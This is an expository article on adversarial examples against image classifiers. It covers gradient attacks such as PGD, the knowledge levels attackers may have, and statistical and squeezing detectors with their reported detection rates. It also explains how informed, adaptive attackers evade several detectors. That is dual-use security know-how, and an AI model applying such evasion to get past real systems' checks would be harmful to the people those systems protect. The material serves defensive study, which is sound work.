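# Adversarial example detection and what detectors can infer about attacker intent

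## Adversarial examples, detectors and the meanings of attacker intent

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The input can be a photograph, a sound recording, an email or a program file. Most research concerns images, where the alteration can be too small for a person to see. A detector is a test or a second model used to decide whether an input is adversarial, so that the system can reject it or pass it to a human reviewer. In a smaller body of work, researchers try to infer the attacker's method, knowledge of the model and goal from inputs that look like attacks.

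The field is older than the current generation of neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words in a spam email could fool a linear filter while keeping the message readable. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" about ten years later, when they found that deep image-recognition networks misclassify pictures after changes that people do not notice.

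### Classifiers, perturbations and distances

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, a face recognition system might distinguish three people, A, B and C. Given a photograph of A, the network receives a list of numbers, x, that give the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into class probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the logits for A, B and C are 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the classifier outputs A.

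An attacker replaces the original input x with x′ = x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. If the altered photograph gives logits of 3, 6 and 1, the system assigns B a probability of about 95% and misidentifies A's face as B's.

To say that a perturbation is small, one needs a distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the three in common use:

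- L0 is the number of pixels that differ between x and x′.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel.

The L0, L2 and L-infinity distances can give very different values for the same change. In a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, adding 0.1 to every pixel gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L-infinity distance of 0.1. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on all three measures. Carlini and Wagner state that no such distance measures human perception perfectly.

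Researchers usually pose the attacker's problem in one of two ways. One is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the class, which is how Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) formally define an adversarial example in *Adversarial Examples*. The other is to fix a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), and find the most damaging change within it. Serban and colleagues also point out that there is often little security reason to require small changes, since in most cases no human is watching the inputs. Other limits on the attacker can matter more. For example, someone who alters malware to get it past a classifier has to keep the malware working.

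### How an attack follows the gradient

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why changes of a few per cent per pixel can be enough to change a classifier's output. The explanation needs only a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker changes every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and ε of 0.1, the score rises by 3.9, although no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of its range. The effect grows with the number of pixels while the L-infinity distance stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

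For a network, the attacker uses the gradient in place of the weights. The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that is large when the model's answer is far from a stated class. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that class. In the example above, the loss for B is 3.07 on the original photograph and 0.05 on the altered one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Whereas training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights, an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels.

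Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a standard test, works as follows when the attacker wants the answer B and has an L-infinity budget of ε:

1. Start from the original photograph, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for class B at the current image.
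3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel by a small step α against it, so that the loss falls.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set: any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value returns to the limit.
5. Repeat until the classifier answers B or the steps run out.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

x(k+1) = Π[ x(k) − α · sign(∇ loss(x(k), B)) ]

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, ε is 0.03, α is 0.01, and brightening the pixel lowers the loss. The pixel moves to 0.51, 0.52 and then 0.53. The fourth step would take it to 0.54, but the projection puts it back at 0.53. This is a targeted attack. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, so the attacker raises the loss for the correct class A by changing the minus sign to a plus.

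Mądry and colleagues ran the untargeted form of the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, but the end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set. One attacker using one image and the same settings can therefore produce many quite different perturbations that work about equally well, so two dissimilar perturbations don't by themselves indicate two attackers.

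Two other attacks recur in the literature on detectors. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of the full size ε, so it is quick to compute but cruder than PGD. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches directly for a small perturbation. Its L2 version minimises the squared L2 distance plus a penalty that stays positive until the target class's logit exceeds all the others. Another setting lets the attacker require a larger margin.

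All of this assumes white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's parameters. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. They can estimate the gradient from many slightly different queries, or compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, as adversarial examples often do.

### What the attacker knows about the detector

A detector gives the attacker a second thing to know about. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, test detectors against attackers at three levels of knowledge, adapted from earlier work by Biggio and colleagues:

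- An attacker unaware of the detector ("zero-knowledge") computes adversarial examples on the undefended classifier.
- An attacker aware of the design only ("limited-knowledge") knows what kind of detector is in place and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. Such an attacker can train a substitute detector on similar data, defeat that, and try the result on the real system.
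- A fully informed attacker ("perfect-knowledge") also has the detector's parameters and can look for an input that fools classifier and detector together.

A fixed attack is computed without regard to the detector, while an adaptive attack is designed around it. The distinction matters when reading published results, because fully informed attackers evaded all ten of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined. The term "zero-knowledge" can be confusing because Biggio and Roli use it for an attacker with only black-box access to the classifier, whereas an attacker unaware of the detector in the 2017 tests may know the classifier completely. Biggio and Roli also doubt that any attacker has no knowledge at all, since someone attacking an image classifier at least knows its task, and so roughly what its training data looked like.

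A detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it wrongly flags. Most detectors compute a score and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other. Carlini and Wagner retested two detectors that had caught about 98% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector on handwritten digits. On small colour photographs, the same designs reached a true positive rate of 70% only with a false positive rate of 40%.

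### Five questions about a suspicious input

A flag answers one question at most. A defender may want answers to five, which get harder roughly in this order:

1. Did someone manipulate the input?
2. By what method?
3. With what knowledge of the model?
4. Towards what technical goal, meaning what model output?
5. For what purpose, meaning what did the attacker hope to gain in the world from that output?

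To tell whether someone manipulated an input, the defender needs the input and an accurate description of ordinary inputs, based either on their pixels or on the values they produce inside the network. That description has to cover ordinary inputs that look unusual, because a detector trained only on clean photographs may flag one that was heavily compressed or taken through a dirty lens.

To identify the attack method, an investigator also needs to make adversarial examples with known attacks for comparison. The investigator usually has to estimate the perturbation too, because the original photograph is seldom available. If the attacker used a method that is not among the candidates, a system that must choose one of them will misidentify the attack.

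Evidence about the attacker's knowledge is weaker, because attackers with different levels of knowledge can succeed with the same attack. Biggio and Roli divide knowledge of the target into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the subject, adds the attacker's data and computing resources, and the code and settings used in training. An image that fools the face system may have been made using the system's own gradients or those of a substitute model. To find out which, the investigator could compare the perturbation with the gradients of several candidate models, or look in the logs for the long runs of near-identical queries that black-box attacks tend to need. An image that also gets past the detector suggests that the attacker knew about the detector, though the attacker may have been lucky.

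When an attack makes the system output B, B may not have been the attacker's technical goal, because an untargeted attack also has to end in some class and may have reached B by chance. Altered photographs of ten different people that are all classified as B would be much better evidence. While an attack is under way, the system may still output A, and the defender has to infer the goal from the direction in which successive queries move.

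To infer the attacker's purpose, the defender needs facts from outside the model, such as who held the account, what that person did after gaining access, and whether anyone had authorised the attempt.

Much of the literature uses "intent", "goal" or "objective" to mean only the technical goal. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *AdvMind*, define the adversary's intent as the target class, for example the person whom the attacker impersonates to a face recognition system. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, describe an attacker by a belief about the model, a set of feasible changes and an objective. The attack is the feasible change that scores highest on the objective, given the attacker's belief about the model. This objective is also a function of model outputs. Choi and colleagues distinguish explaining an attack from identifying the attacker behind it, and they prove that different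 attackers can produce the same attack on linear models.

Biggio and Roli's account of the attacker's goal is broader. It covers the kind of harm to the system (integrity, availability or privacy), whether the attacker targets particular samples or any samples, and whether they need a specific wrong class or any wrong class. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts objectives by the same three kinds of harm. Both describe what happens to the system rather than why the attacker does it. Someone who violates a classifier's integrity might want money, a publication or a bug bounty.

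### One image, two purposes

Suppose a bank lets customers sign in with a photograph, and an impostor wants to get into customer B's account. The impostor takes a photograph of A and runs PGD on a copy of the bank's model, with B as the target class. The bank has also hired a security tester to find out whether this can happen. The tester runs the same attack with the same photograph, model copy, ε, α and number of steps. Neither uses a random start, so the two images are identical pixel for pixel. The images would also be identical if the tester obtained the impostor's image and resubmitted it.

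Both people manipulated the photograph with PGD, with full knowledge of the classifier, and had the same technical goal of making the system answer B. Their purposes differ, but no improvement in detectors would reveal the difference from the image, because a detector computes its result from its input and here the inputs are the same. The image is equally likely under either story, so it should not change the bank's estimate of who sent it. If the bank thought beforehand that one in five such submissions came from its testers, it should still think so afterwards. A signed contract with a test window, the account that sent the image, or a transfer out of B's savings ten minutes later could all change that estimate.

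An attacker with a single intent can also pursue different technical goals. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer either escape recognition (an untargeted attack) or pass as somebody else (a targeted attack). A fraudster could use whichever one a particular check required.

Both halves of the bank example have real counterparts. Vassilev and colleagues list one case as a demonstration that led to no attack in the wild: researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection by training a copy of its model and studying the copy. They also report that ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state workforce agencies used to check identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. The benefit claim behind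 the identity check is much better evidence of that purpose than the mask alone.

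## Statistical tests on images and on a network's internal features

Statistical detectors try to determine whether someone manipulated an input. They all assume that ordinary inputs follow some probability distribution and that adversarial inputs fall outside it or where ordinary inputs are rare. If that is right, a defender who can describe ordinary inputs well enough can flag whatever doesn't fit, even if the attack is new.

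*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) gives a geometric reason to believe this. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and many researchers think that real photographs lie on or near a thin surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible images. Moving along the surface changes what the picture shows, for example by gradually turning one person's face into another's. An adversarial perturbation changes the classifier's answer without changing what the picture shows, so Feinman and colleagues infer, without proving it, that the perturbation pushes the image off the surface. They also point out a difficult case, in which the altered image ends up very close to the surface for the wrong class.

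Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argue by contradiction that adversarial examples have a different distribution from the training data. If the distributions were the same, the classifier would classify adversarial examples correctly. The argument works for a large collection of misclassified inputs, since the classifier gets most of its training data right. A single misclassified input isn't enough, because classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary inputs. The argument also doesn't show how large the difference is, or how many inputs a defender would need to notice it.

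Statistical tests can judge inputs in batches or one at a time. A batch test compares a group of recent inputs with a reference set of ordinary ones. It can detect a difference too faint to show in any one image, but it can only flag the group as a whole. A bank using such a test might find that something was wrong with its last 50 sign-in photographs without knowing which to reject. A single-input test scores each photograph separately.

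### Comparing batches with maximum mean discrepancy

The batch test of Grosse and colleagues uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let X be a set of ordinary inputs and Y the batch under test. For any function f, one can average f over X, average it over Y and subtract. The MMD is the largest difference that any function in a chosen family produces:

MMD(X, Y) = max over f of [ mean of f(x) − mean of f(y) ]

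If the family contained every function, any two different sets would look far apart. A kernel k, which measures how similar two inputs are, restricts it to smooth functions. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The maximum then depends only on average similarities:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

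Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between two ordinary inputs, 0.7 between two inputs in the batch, and 0.5 between an ordinary input and one in the batch. MMD² is then 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If all three averages were equal, MMD² would be zero.

A permutation test shows whether 0.3 is more than chance would produce:

1. Compute the MMD for the real X and Y.
2. Pool all the inputs and shuffle them into two new sets of the same sizes.
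3. Compute the MMD for the shuffled sets.
4. Repeat many times, and flag Y if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

If X and Y come from the same distribution, the real split is just another random split, so the test flags an ordinary batch at most about 5% of the time. Grosse and colleagues use bootstrapping, a similar procedure, with 10,000 rounds of resampling.

They tried the test on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits), on Android apps, and on blood serum data from people with and without breast cancer. They counted a batch size as sufficient only if the test flagged all 200 random batches of that size. Fifty adversarial inputs were enough for most combinations of data and attack, and ten were enough for some. On MNIST, an attack that alters only a few pixels required batches of 100. When an attack on a decision tree changed about one pixel per image, the test failed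 even with 500 images. Carlini and Wagner later found that the test failed to detect their own attack on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes), even with all 10,000 test images in the batch.

### Principal components and the example of steganalysis

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, score single images by their pixels. They use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training images vary and ranks them from the most variation to the least. If x is an image minus the average training image, the columns of U are these directions, and Σ holds the variance along each of them, the detector computes

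z = Σ^(−1/2) Uᵀ x

Each entry of z gives the image's position along one direction, measured in standard deviations of the training images. A shift of 0.05 changes the entry by 0.05 along a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but by 5 where it is 0.01. An attack that ignores these statistics will therefore tend to show up in the last entries, where the standard deviations are smallest. The detector's score is the variance of those entries, starting from the 700th of 784 on MNIST and the 2,500th of 3,072 on CIFAR-10.

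Hendrycks and Gimpel report their results as an AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positive rate against false positive rate. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image has a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Against the fast gradient sign method, the detector's AUC was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of somewhat larger photographs. Against an attack that takes many small steps, its AUC was 100%, 92.8% and 92.4% on the same three datasets, respectively.

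They also tried to evade the detector by adding a term to the attack's loss that keeps the score within one standard deviation of the average for ordinary images. This attack found no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner later evaded the detector and traced its success on MNIST to border pixels that are almost always black in ordinary digits.

Image forensics has a longer history with this kind of contest. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, 2018) compares adversarial attacks with steganography, which hides a message in an image by changing pixels slightly. Steganalysis is the attempt to tell such images from untouched ones. People who hide messages know the common tests and choose the pixels where a change will be hardest to notice. Forgers likewise cover the traces they expect an investigator to look for. Researchers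 in image forensics assume a strategic opponent, who uses whatever is known about the likely defences.

Schöttle and colleagues adapt one of the earliest steganalysis methods. It predicts each pixel's value as half the sum of the four neighbours that share a side with it, minus a quarter of the sum of the four at its corners. If a pixel of 0.5 is surrounded by pixels of 0.2, the prediction is 0.2 and the error is 0.3. The score is a weighted average of these errors over the image, with more weight on smooth areas, where prediction is easier.

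The filter's threshold was the highest score among 50,000 ordinary MNIST digits, and it produced no false positives on the test images. Against PGD on a normally trained classifier, the filter detected none of the adversarial images at a budget ε of 0.05, 52.9% at 0.1 and all of them at 0.2. It did much worse when the attacker targeted a classifier trained on adversarial examples to resist them, apparently because the changes to neighbouring pixels were more uniform and so easier to predict. It detected 4.7% of those images at ε = 0.3 and 84.8% at 0.4. Together, the filter and the resistant classifier kept overall accuracy at 96% or more for every budget tested.

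The attacks in this experiment used full knowledge of the classifier but ignored the filter. The results therefore show that a crude forensic tool can catch large perturbations, but not how well it would work against the strategic opponent the paper describes. Such an opponent could confine the changes to textured areas, as people do when hiding messages in images.

### Density and dropout uncertainty

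Two images of the same object can differ in most of their pixels. Feinman and colleagues therefore compare images by the values in the network's last hidden layer, the one before the logits, where images of the same class tend to lie closer together. Write φ(x) for these values. If the classifier assigns x to class t, the detector measures how close φ(x) lies to the training images of that class, X_t:

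density(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

A training image at distance zero contributes 1 to the sum, one at distance σ contributes 0.37, and one at 2σ contributes 0.018. A low density means the image is far from other members of its supposed class. The formula printed in Carlini and Wagner omits the minus sign in the exponent. Without it, the image at 2σ would contribute 54.6, and the images farthest from the class would seem the most typical of it.

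The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If σ is too small, the density estimate has an isolated spike at every training image, and if it is too large, every image looks equally typical. Feinman and colleagues tracked a few digits through a step-by-step attack. The density for the original class fell while the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed around when the classifier's prediction changed.

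An altered image that lies close to the wrong class can have a normal density, so Feinman and colleagues add a second score based on dropout. Dropout means switching off randomly chosen units of the network, normally only during training. Here the defender keeps it on, runs the same image T = 50 times and measures how much the output probabilities y vary:

U(x) = mean of ‖yᵢ‖² − ‖mean of yᵢ‖²

If the output is the same every time, U is zero. If a two-class network outputs (1, 0) in half of the runs and (0, 1) in the other half, the first term is 1, the second is 0.5, and U is 0.5. Images near the boundary between two classes should give high values, because small changes to the network can change the answer.

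That reasoning fails when the attacker goes well past the boundary. In one version of the step-by-step attack, the search continued long after the first wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, only 4% of the resulting images had higher dropout uncertainty than their originals, compared with 83.4% when the attack stopped at the first wrong answer. Density was still lower for 98.8% of the images from the longer search.

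The researchers combined the two scores with logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs them. They trained it on adversarial examples from the attacks used in the test, and counted images with random noise as ordinary so that the detector would not just flag noise. The overall AUC was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Carlini and Wagner later found that the density score didn't work on CIFAR-10 even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. They also evaded the dropout score, though this took larger perturbations than evading any other detector they tested.

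### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Density can miss differences in how an image's neighbours are arranged. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) give an example of two points with the same density and the same average distance to their neighbours, one in an ordinary region and the other in an adversarial one. They instead measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points are evenly spread, doubling the radius around one of them takes in twice as many neighbours on a line, four times as many on a plane and eight times as many in a solid. The growth rate therefore gives a local dimension, even where the data do not fill a regular shape.

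To estimate it, one takes the distances r₁ to r_k from the image to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

LID(x) = − [ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms of 1/4, 2/4 and 4/4 are −1.386, −0.693 and 0. Their average is −0.693, so the estimate is 1/0.693, or about 1.44. For distances of 3, 3.5 and 4, the estimate is about 7.1. A high value means the neighbours are at nearly the same distance. Multiplying every distance by ten doesn't change the estimate, because the formula uses only ratios of distances.

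Ma and colleagues expect high values for adversarial images because an image between classes has neighbours from several classes, which together span more dimensions than one class does. They compute the estimate at every layer of the network, using the image's 20 or 30 nearest neighbours among 100 randomly chosen training images, and train a logistic regression on these estimates.

This detector had an AUC of 99.2% on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN against an optimisation-based, Carlini-Wagner-type attack. Its AUC was only 82.4% against the simple one-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10. A detector trained only on the one-step attack still had an AUC between 82.3% and 93.3% against four others. This helps a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect. It also suggests that the score is of little use for identifying the attack method, since quite different attacks raise it in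 a similar way.

Ma and colleagues tested their detector against an informed attacker by adding the local dimension at one layer to the attack's loss. The detector caught every attempt when it used all layers, and at least 95.7% when it used that one layer. The attack's weakness may explain these results as much as the detector's strength, because the list of nearest neighbours changes as the image changes, which makes the score hard to reduce by following a gradient. Soon afterwards, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found the detector ineffective on adversarial examples computed on a different network, even though the attack did not target the detector.

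### Mahalanobis distance and the effect of noise on logits

Lee and colleagues proposed a simpler description of ordinary features in 2018. They model each class as a cloud with a centre μ_c and a shape S that all the classes share, and measure the distance to the nearest centre:

d²(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary inputs vary little. Suppose a class is centred at (0, 0) and has two independent features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The squared distance from the centre is then 1 for the point (1, 0) and 100 for the point (0, 1), although both points have the same Euclidean distance from it. The method needs only the class averages and one covariance matrix, whereas the density score needs the stored features of the training images. An attacker who knows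 these values can add the distance to the attack's loss and compute its gradient.

In 2019 Roth and colleagues looked instead at how the logits move when the defender adds random noise to the input. Let y be the class that the network chose, z some other class, f the logits and η the noise. The statistic is

g(z) = mean over η of [ f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η) ] − [ f_z(x) − f_y(x) ]

One statistical test measures how much each other class's logit gains on that of the network's chosen class when noise is added to the image. A perturbation tuned to one exact image tends to lose its effect under noise. Suppose a photograph of A has been altered so that the network assigns it to B, with logits of 3 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C, and the average logits under noise are 4.5, 5 and 1. The gap between A and B shrinks from 3 to 0.5, so A gains 2.5, while C gains only 1. The defender compares each gain with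 those seen on ordinary photographs that the network assigns to B, and flags the image if one is abnormally large.

The same calculation can recover the original class. The detector replaces B with the class whose gain is most abnormal, here A, and Roth and colleagues reported that this corrected many of the wrong answers. The correction identifies the class the attacker started from, but not whether the attacker was aiming for B. Later attacks designed to evade the test succeeded.

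### USAD

Batch tests have improved since 2017. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of MMD, which mainly detects a shift in the average of the features and so can miss a batch whose average is normal but whose spread is abnormal. It replaces MMD with two statistics computed on features from late in the network.

The first, variance discrepancy, compares how widely the two sets are scattered. For a set Z and a kernel k,

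V(Z) = mean k(φ(z), φ(z)) − mean k(φ(z), φ(z′)), and VD = ( V(X) − V(Y) )²

With a Gaussian kernel, the first term of V is always 1. If the average similarity is 0.8 between two ordinary images and 0.5 between two images in the batch, V is 0.2 for the ordinary images and 0.5 for the batch, and VD is 0.09.

The second, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures how the features of each image respond to noise. The defender makes K noisy copies of an image x and computes the covariance matrix of their features, which records how much the features vary and in which directions:

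C(x) = 1/(K − 1) · Σ ( φ(x + δᵢ) − φ̄ )( φ(x + δᵢ) − φ̄ )ᵀ

Here δᵢ is the noise in copy i and φ̄ is the average of φ over the copies. PCD is the squared MMD between the matrices from the ordinary images and those from the batch. The idea resembles that of Roth and colleagues, since adversarial images are often near a decision boundary and react more to noise.

USAD combines VD and PCD into a single number, T = tᵀ S⁻¹ t, where t = (VD, PCD) and S is their covariance over pairs of ordinary batches. This puts the two statistics on a common scale and gives less weight to the variation they share. A permutation test sets the threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level, and that the detection rate approaches 100% as both sets of inputs grow, provided the adversarial inputs change at least one of the two statistics.

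In the main experiments, the threshold allowed 5% false alarms. Against PGD on CIFAR-10 with ε = 4/255, USAD flagged every batch of ten adversarial images, compared with 29.2% for a recent MMD test on network features and 75.2% for the best of the other methods. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knows the test by running PGD with a loss that also keeps the relevant statistic small. The table gives the share of adversarial batches flagged.

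| Statistic | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD alone | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VD alone | Adaptive | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| PCD alone | PGD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| PCD alone | Adaptive | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| USAD | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | Adaptive | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

The attacker can apparently restore the overall spread to normal quite easily, but has more trouble making the images stable under noise while keeping them misclassified. The combined test withstands this attack much better than either part alone. However, the test's designers also designed the attack, and Hendrycks and Gimpel, as well as Ma and colleagues, also reported that their detectors had survived their own attacks.

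Mixing in ordinary images also weakens the signal. USAD detected 90% of batches of 50 that contained 20 PGD images, but only 35% of those that contained ten. VD alone still flagged 77.8% of the batches with ten. It works best on diluted batches, but it is also the statistic that an informed attacker can suppress most easily. An impostor at the bank may need only one successful photograph, which is much harder for any batch test to detect than a batch full of attacks.

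### Unusual inputs and harmless causes

A low density or a high MMD indicates that an input or batch is unusual under a particular description, but harmless inputs can be unusual too. On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues measured an MMD of 0.105 between two sets of ordinary digits. Digits altered by the fast gradient sign method had an MMD of 0.281 or 0.603, depending on the perturbation budget. Mirrored digits had 0.306, and digits resampled at a lower resolution had 2.159, far higher than the attacked digits. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for USAD, which tests whether two distributions are equal and can therefore flag a harmless shift.

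Feinman et al. and Ma et al. added noisy images to the ordinary examples. This accounts for random noise but not for other harmless changes, such as the bank's customers starting to use a new phone camera.

The density score also does not identify the attacker's goal. The detector compares the image with class B only because the classifier labeled it B, so a targeted attack, an untargeted attack and an unaltered but badly lit photograph of A can all have the same density.

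## Feature squeezing and auxiliary detector networks

A density or distance score depends on a good description of ordinary images, which is hard to build for varied photographs. A defender can avoid this problem by altering the image slightly and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. Roth and colleagues altered images with random noise, while *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) used operations that remove detail.

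Xu and colleagues start from the idea that digital images hold more detail than a classifier needs. A greyscale pixel usually has 256 possible values, yet people can read handwritten digits in pure black and white. The unneeded values give an attacker room for small changes. If the defender removes them, an ordinary image should keep its class, while an adversarial perturbation should lose much of its effect. Xu and colleagues call an operation that removes these values a squeezer.

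### Bit depth and smoothing

Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel to one of a smaller number of levels. For a pixel value p between 0 and 1 and a depth of i bits, the squeezed value is

round( p × (2^i − 1) ) / (2^i − 1)

Four bits give 16 levels, so a pixel of 0.52 rounds to 8/15, or 0.533. If an attacker raises the pixel to 0.55, it still rounds to 0.533, and the change disappears. However, if an attacker raises a pixel from 0.56 to 0.59, it rounds to 9/15 instead of 8/15, and a change of 0.03 becomes one of 0.067.

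With 1 bit, every pixel becomes black or white, so a change of 0.3 has no effect on a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. On MNIST, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary digits fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%. The loss is much greater for colour photographs, because 1 bit for each of red, green and blue leaves only eight colours, so Xu and colleagues mostly used 4 or 5 bits there.

Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window of neighbours. If an attacker turns one pixel white in an area where every pixel has a value of 0.2, a 3 by 3 window around it holds eight values of 0.2 and one of 1. The median is 0.2, so the white pixel disappears, whereas bit-depth reduction would have left it white. Xu and colleagues also used non-local means, which averages similar patches from across the image so that noise tends to cancel out.

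Which squeezer works depends on the attack. On MNIST, reducing each pixel to 1 bit let the model correctly classify every digit altered by the L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but none altered by the L0 version, which makes large changes to a few pixels. Median smoothing with a 3 by 3 window let it correctly classify 67% or 59% of the L0 examples, depending on how the target class was chosen.

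### The score and its threshold

A defender could simply squeeze every image and trust the new answer. Xu and colleagues advise against it. An attacker who knows about a 1-bit squeezer can build an image entirely from pixels of 0.49 and 0.51, which looks plain grey to a person but turns into any black-and-white picture the attacker likes. They therefore compare the class probabilities before and after squeezing. If g(x) is the list of probabilities for image x, the score is the L1 distance between the two lists, meaning the sum of the absolute differences:

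score(x) = Σ | g_c(x) − g_c(squeezed x) |, summed over the classes c

Suppose the bank's face system assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.90 for B, 0.08 for A and 0.02 for C. After squeezing, they are 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, so the score is 0.75 + 0.72 + 0.03 = 1.50. If squeezing had changed the probabilities only to 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03, the score would have been 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08. The highest possible score is 2, which occurs when one class has a probability of 1 before squeezing and another has a probability of 1 afterwards.

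Since the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, the detector runs several squeezers and keeps the largest score. If bit-depth reduction gives 0.08 and median smoothing gives 1.50, the image's score is 1.50. The drawback is that an ordinary image's score also comes from whichever squeezer damages it most.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only ordinary images, choosing a value that at most 5% of them exceeded. The threshold was 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.1402 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2128 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The detector would therefore flag an image with a score of 1.50 on all three datasets, but one with a score of 0.08 only on MNIST, where squeezing hardly affects an ordinary digit.

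### Detection rates for feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on eleven attacks, which came from seven methods, four of them run with two choices of target class. They left out one method on MNIST and another on ImageNet. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. The true positive rates below cover only adversarial examples that fooled the classifier.

| Images | Squeezers | True positive rate | False positive rate |
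|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 bit, median | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits, median, non-local means | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5 bits, median, non-local means | 85.94% | 8.33% |

Setting the threshold required no adversarial examples, but Xu and colleagues chose the squeezers by trying several combinations and keeping the one that detected the most examples from these same attacks. Detection rates also varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of the examples from each version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and these versions made up six of the eleven attacks, which raises the average. It caught only 55% from the basic iterative method (essentially PGD without a random start) and 20.8% from the fast gradient sign method, the simplest attack tested. Xu and colleagues suspect that squeezers are better suited to small perturbations than to the larger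 ones these two older attacks make.

A stricter limit on false positives also lowers the detection rate considerably. Xu and colleagues compared feature squeezing with MagNet, a detector that passes the image through a trained network instead of a fixed squeezer, by matching MagNet's false positive rates. At a rate of 0.40% on MNIST, feature squeezing detected 78.75% of successful adversarial examples and MagNet detected 95.61%. At 1.28% on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected 61.88% and MagNet 50.46%.

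The detector also flagged 20% to 25% of adversarial examples that had failed to fool the classifier. That is well above the false positive rate, and these detections could alert a defender to an attacker who hasn't succeeded yet.

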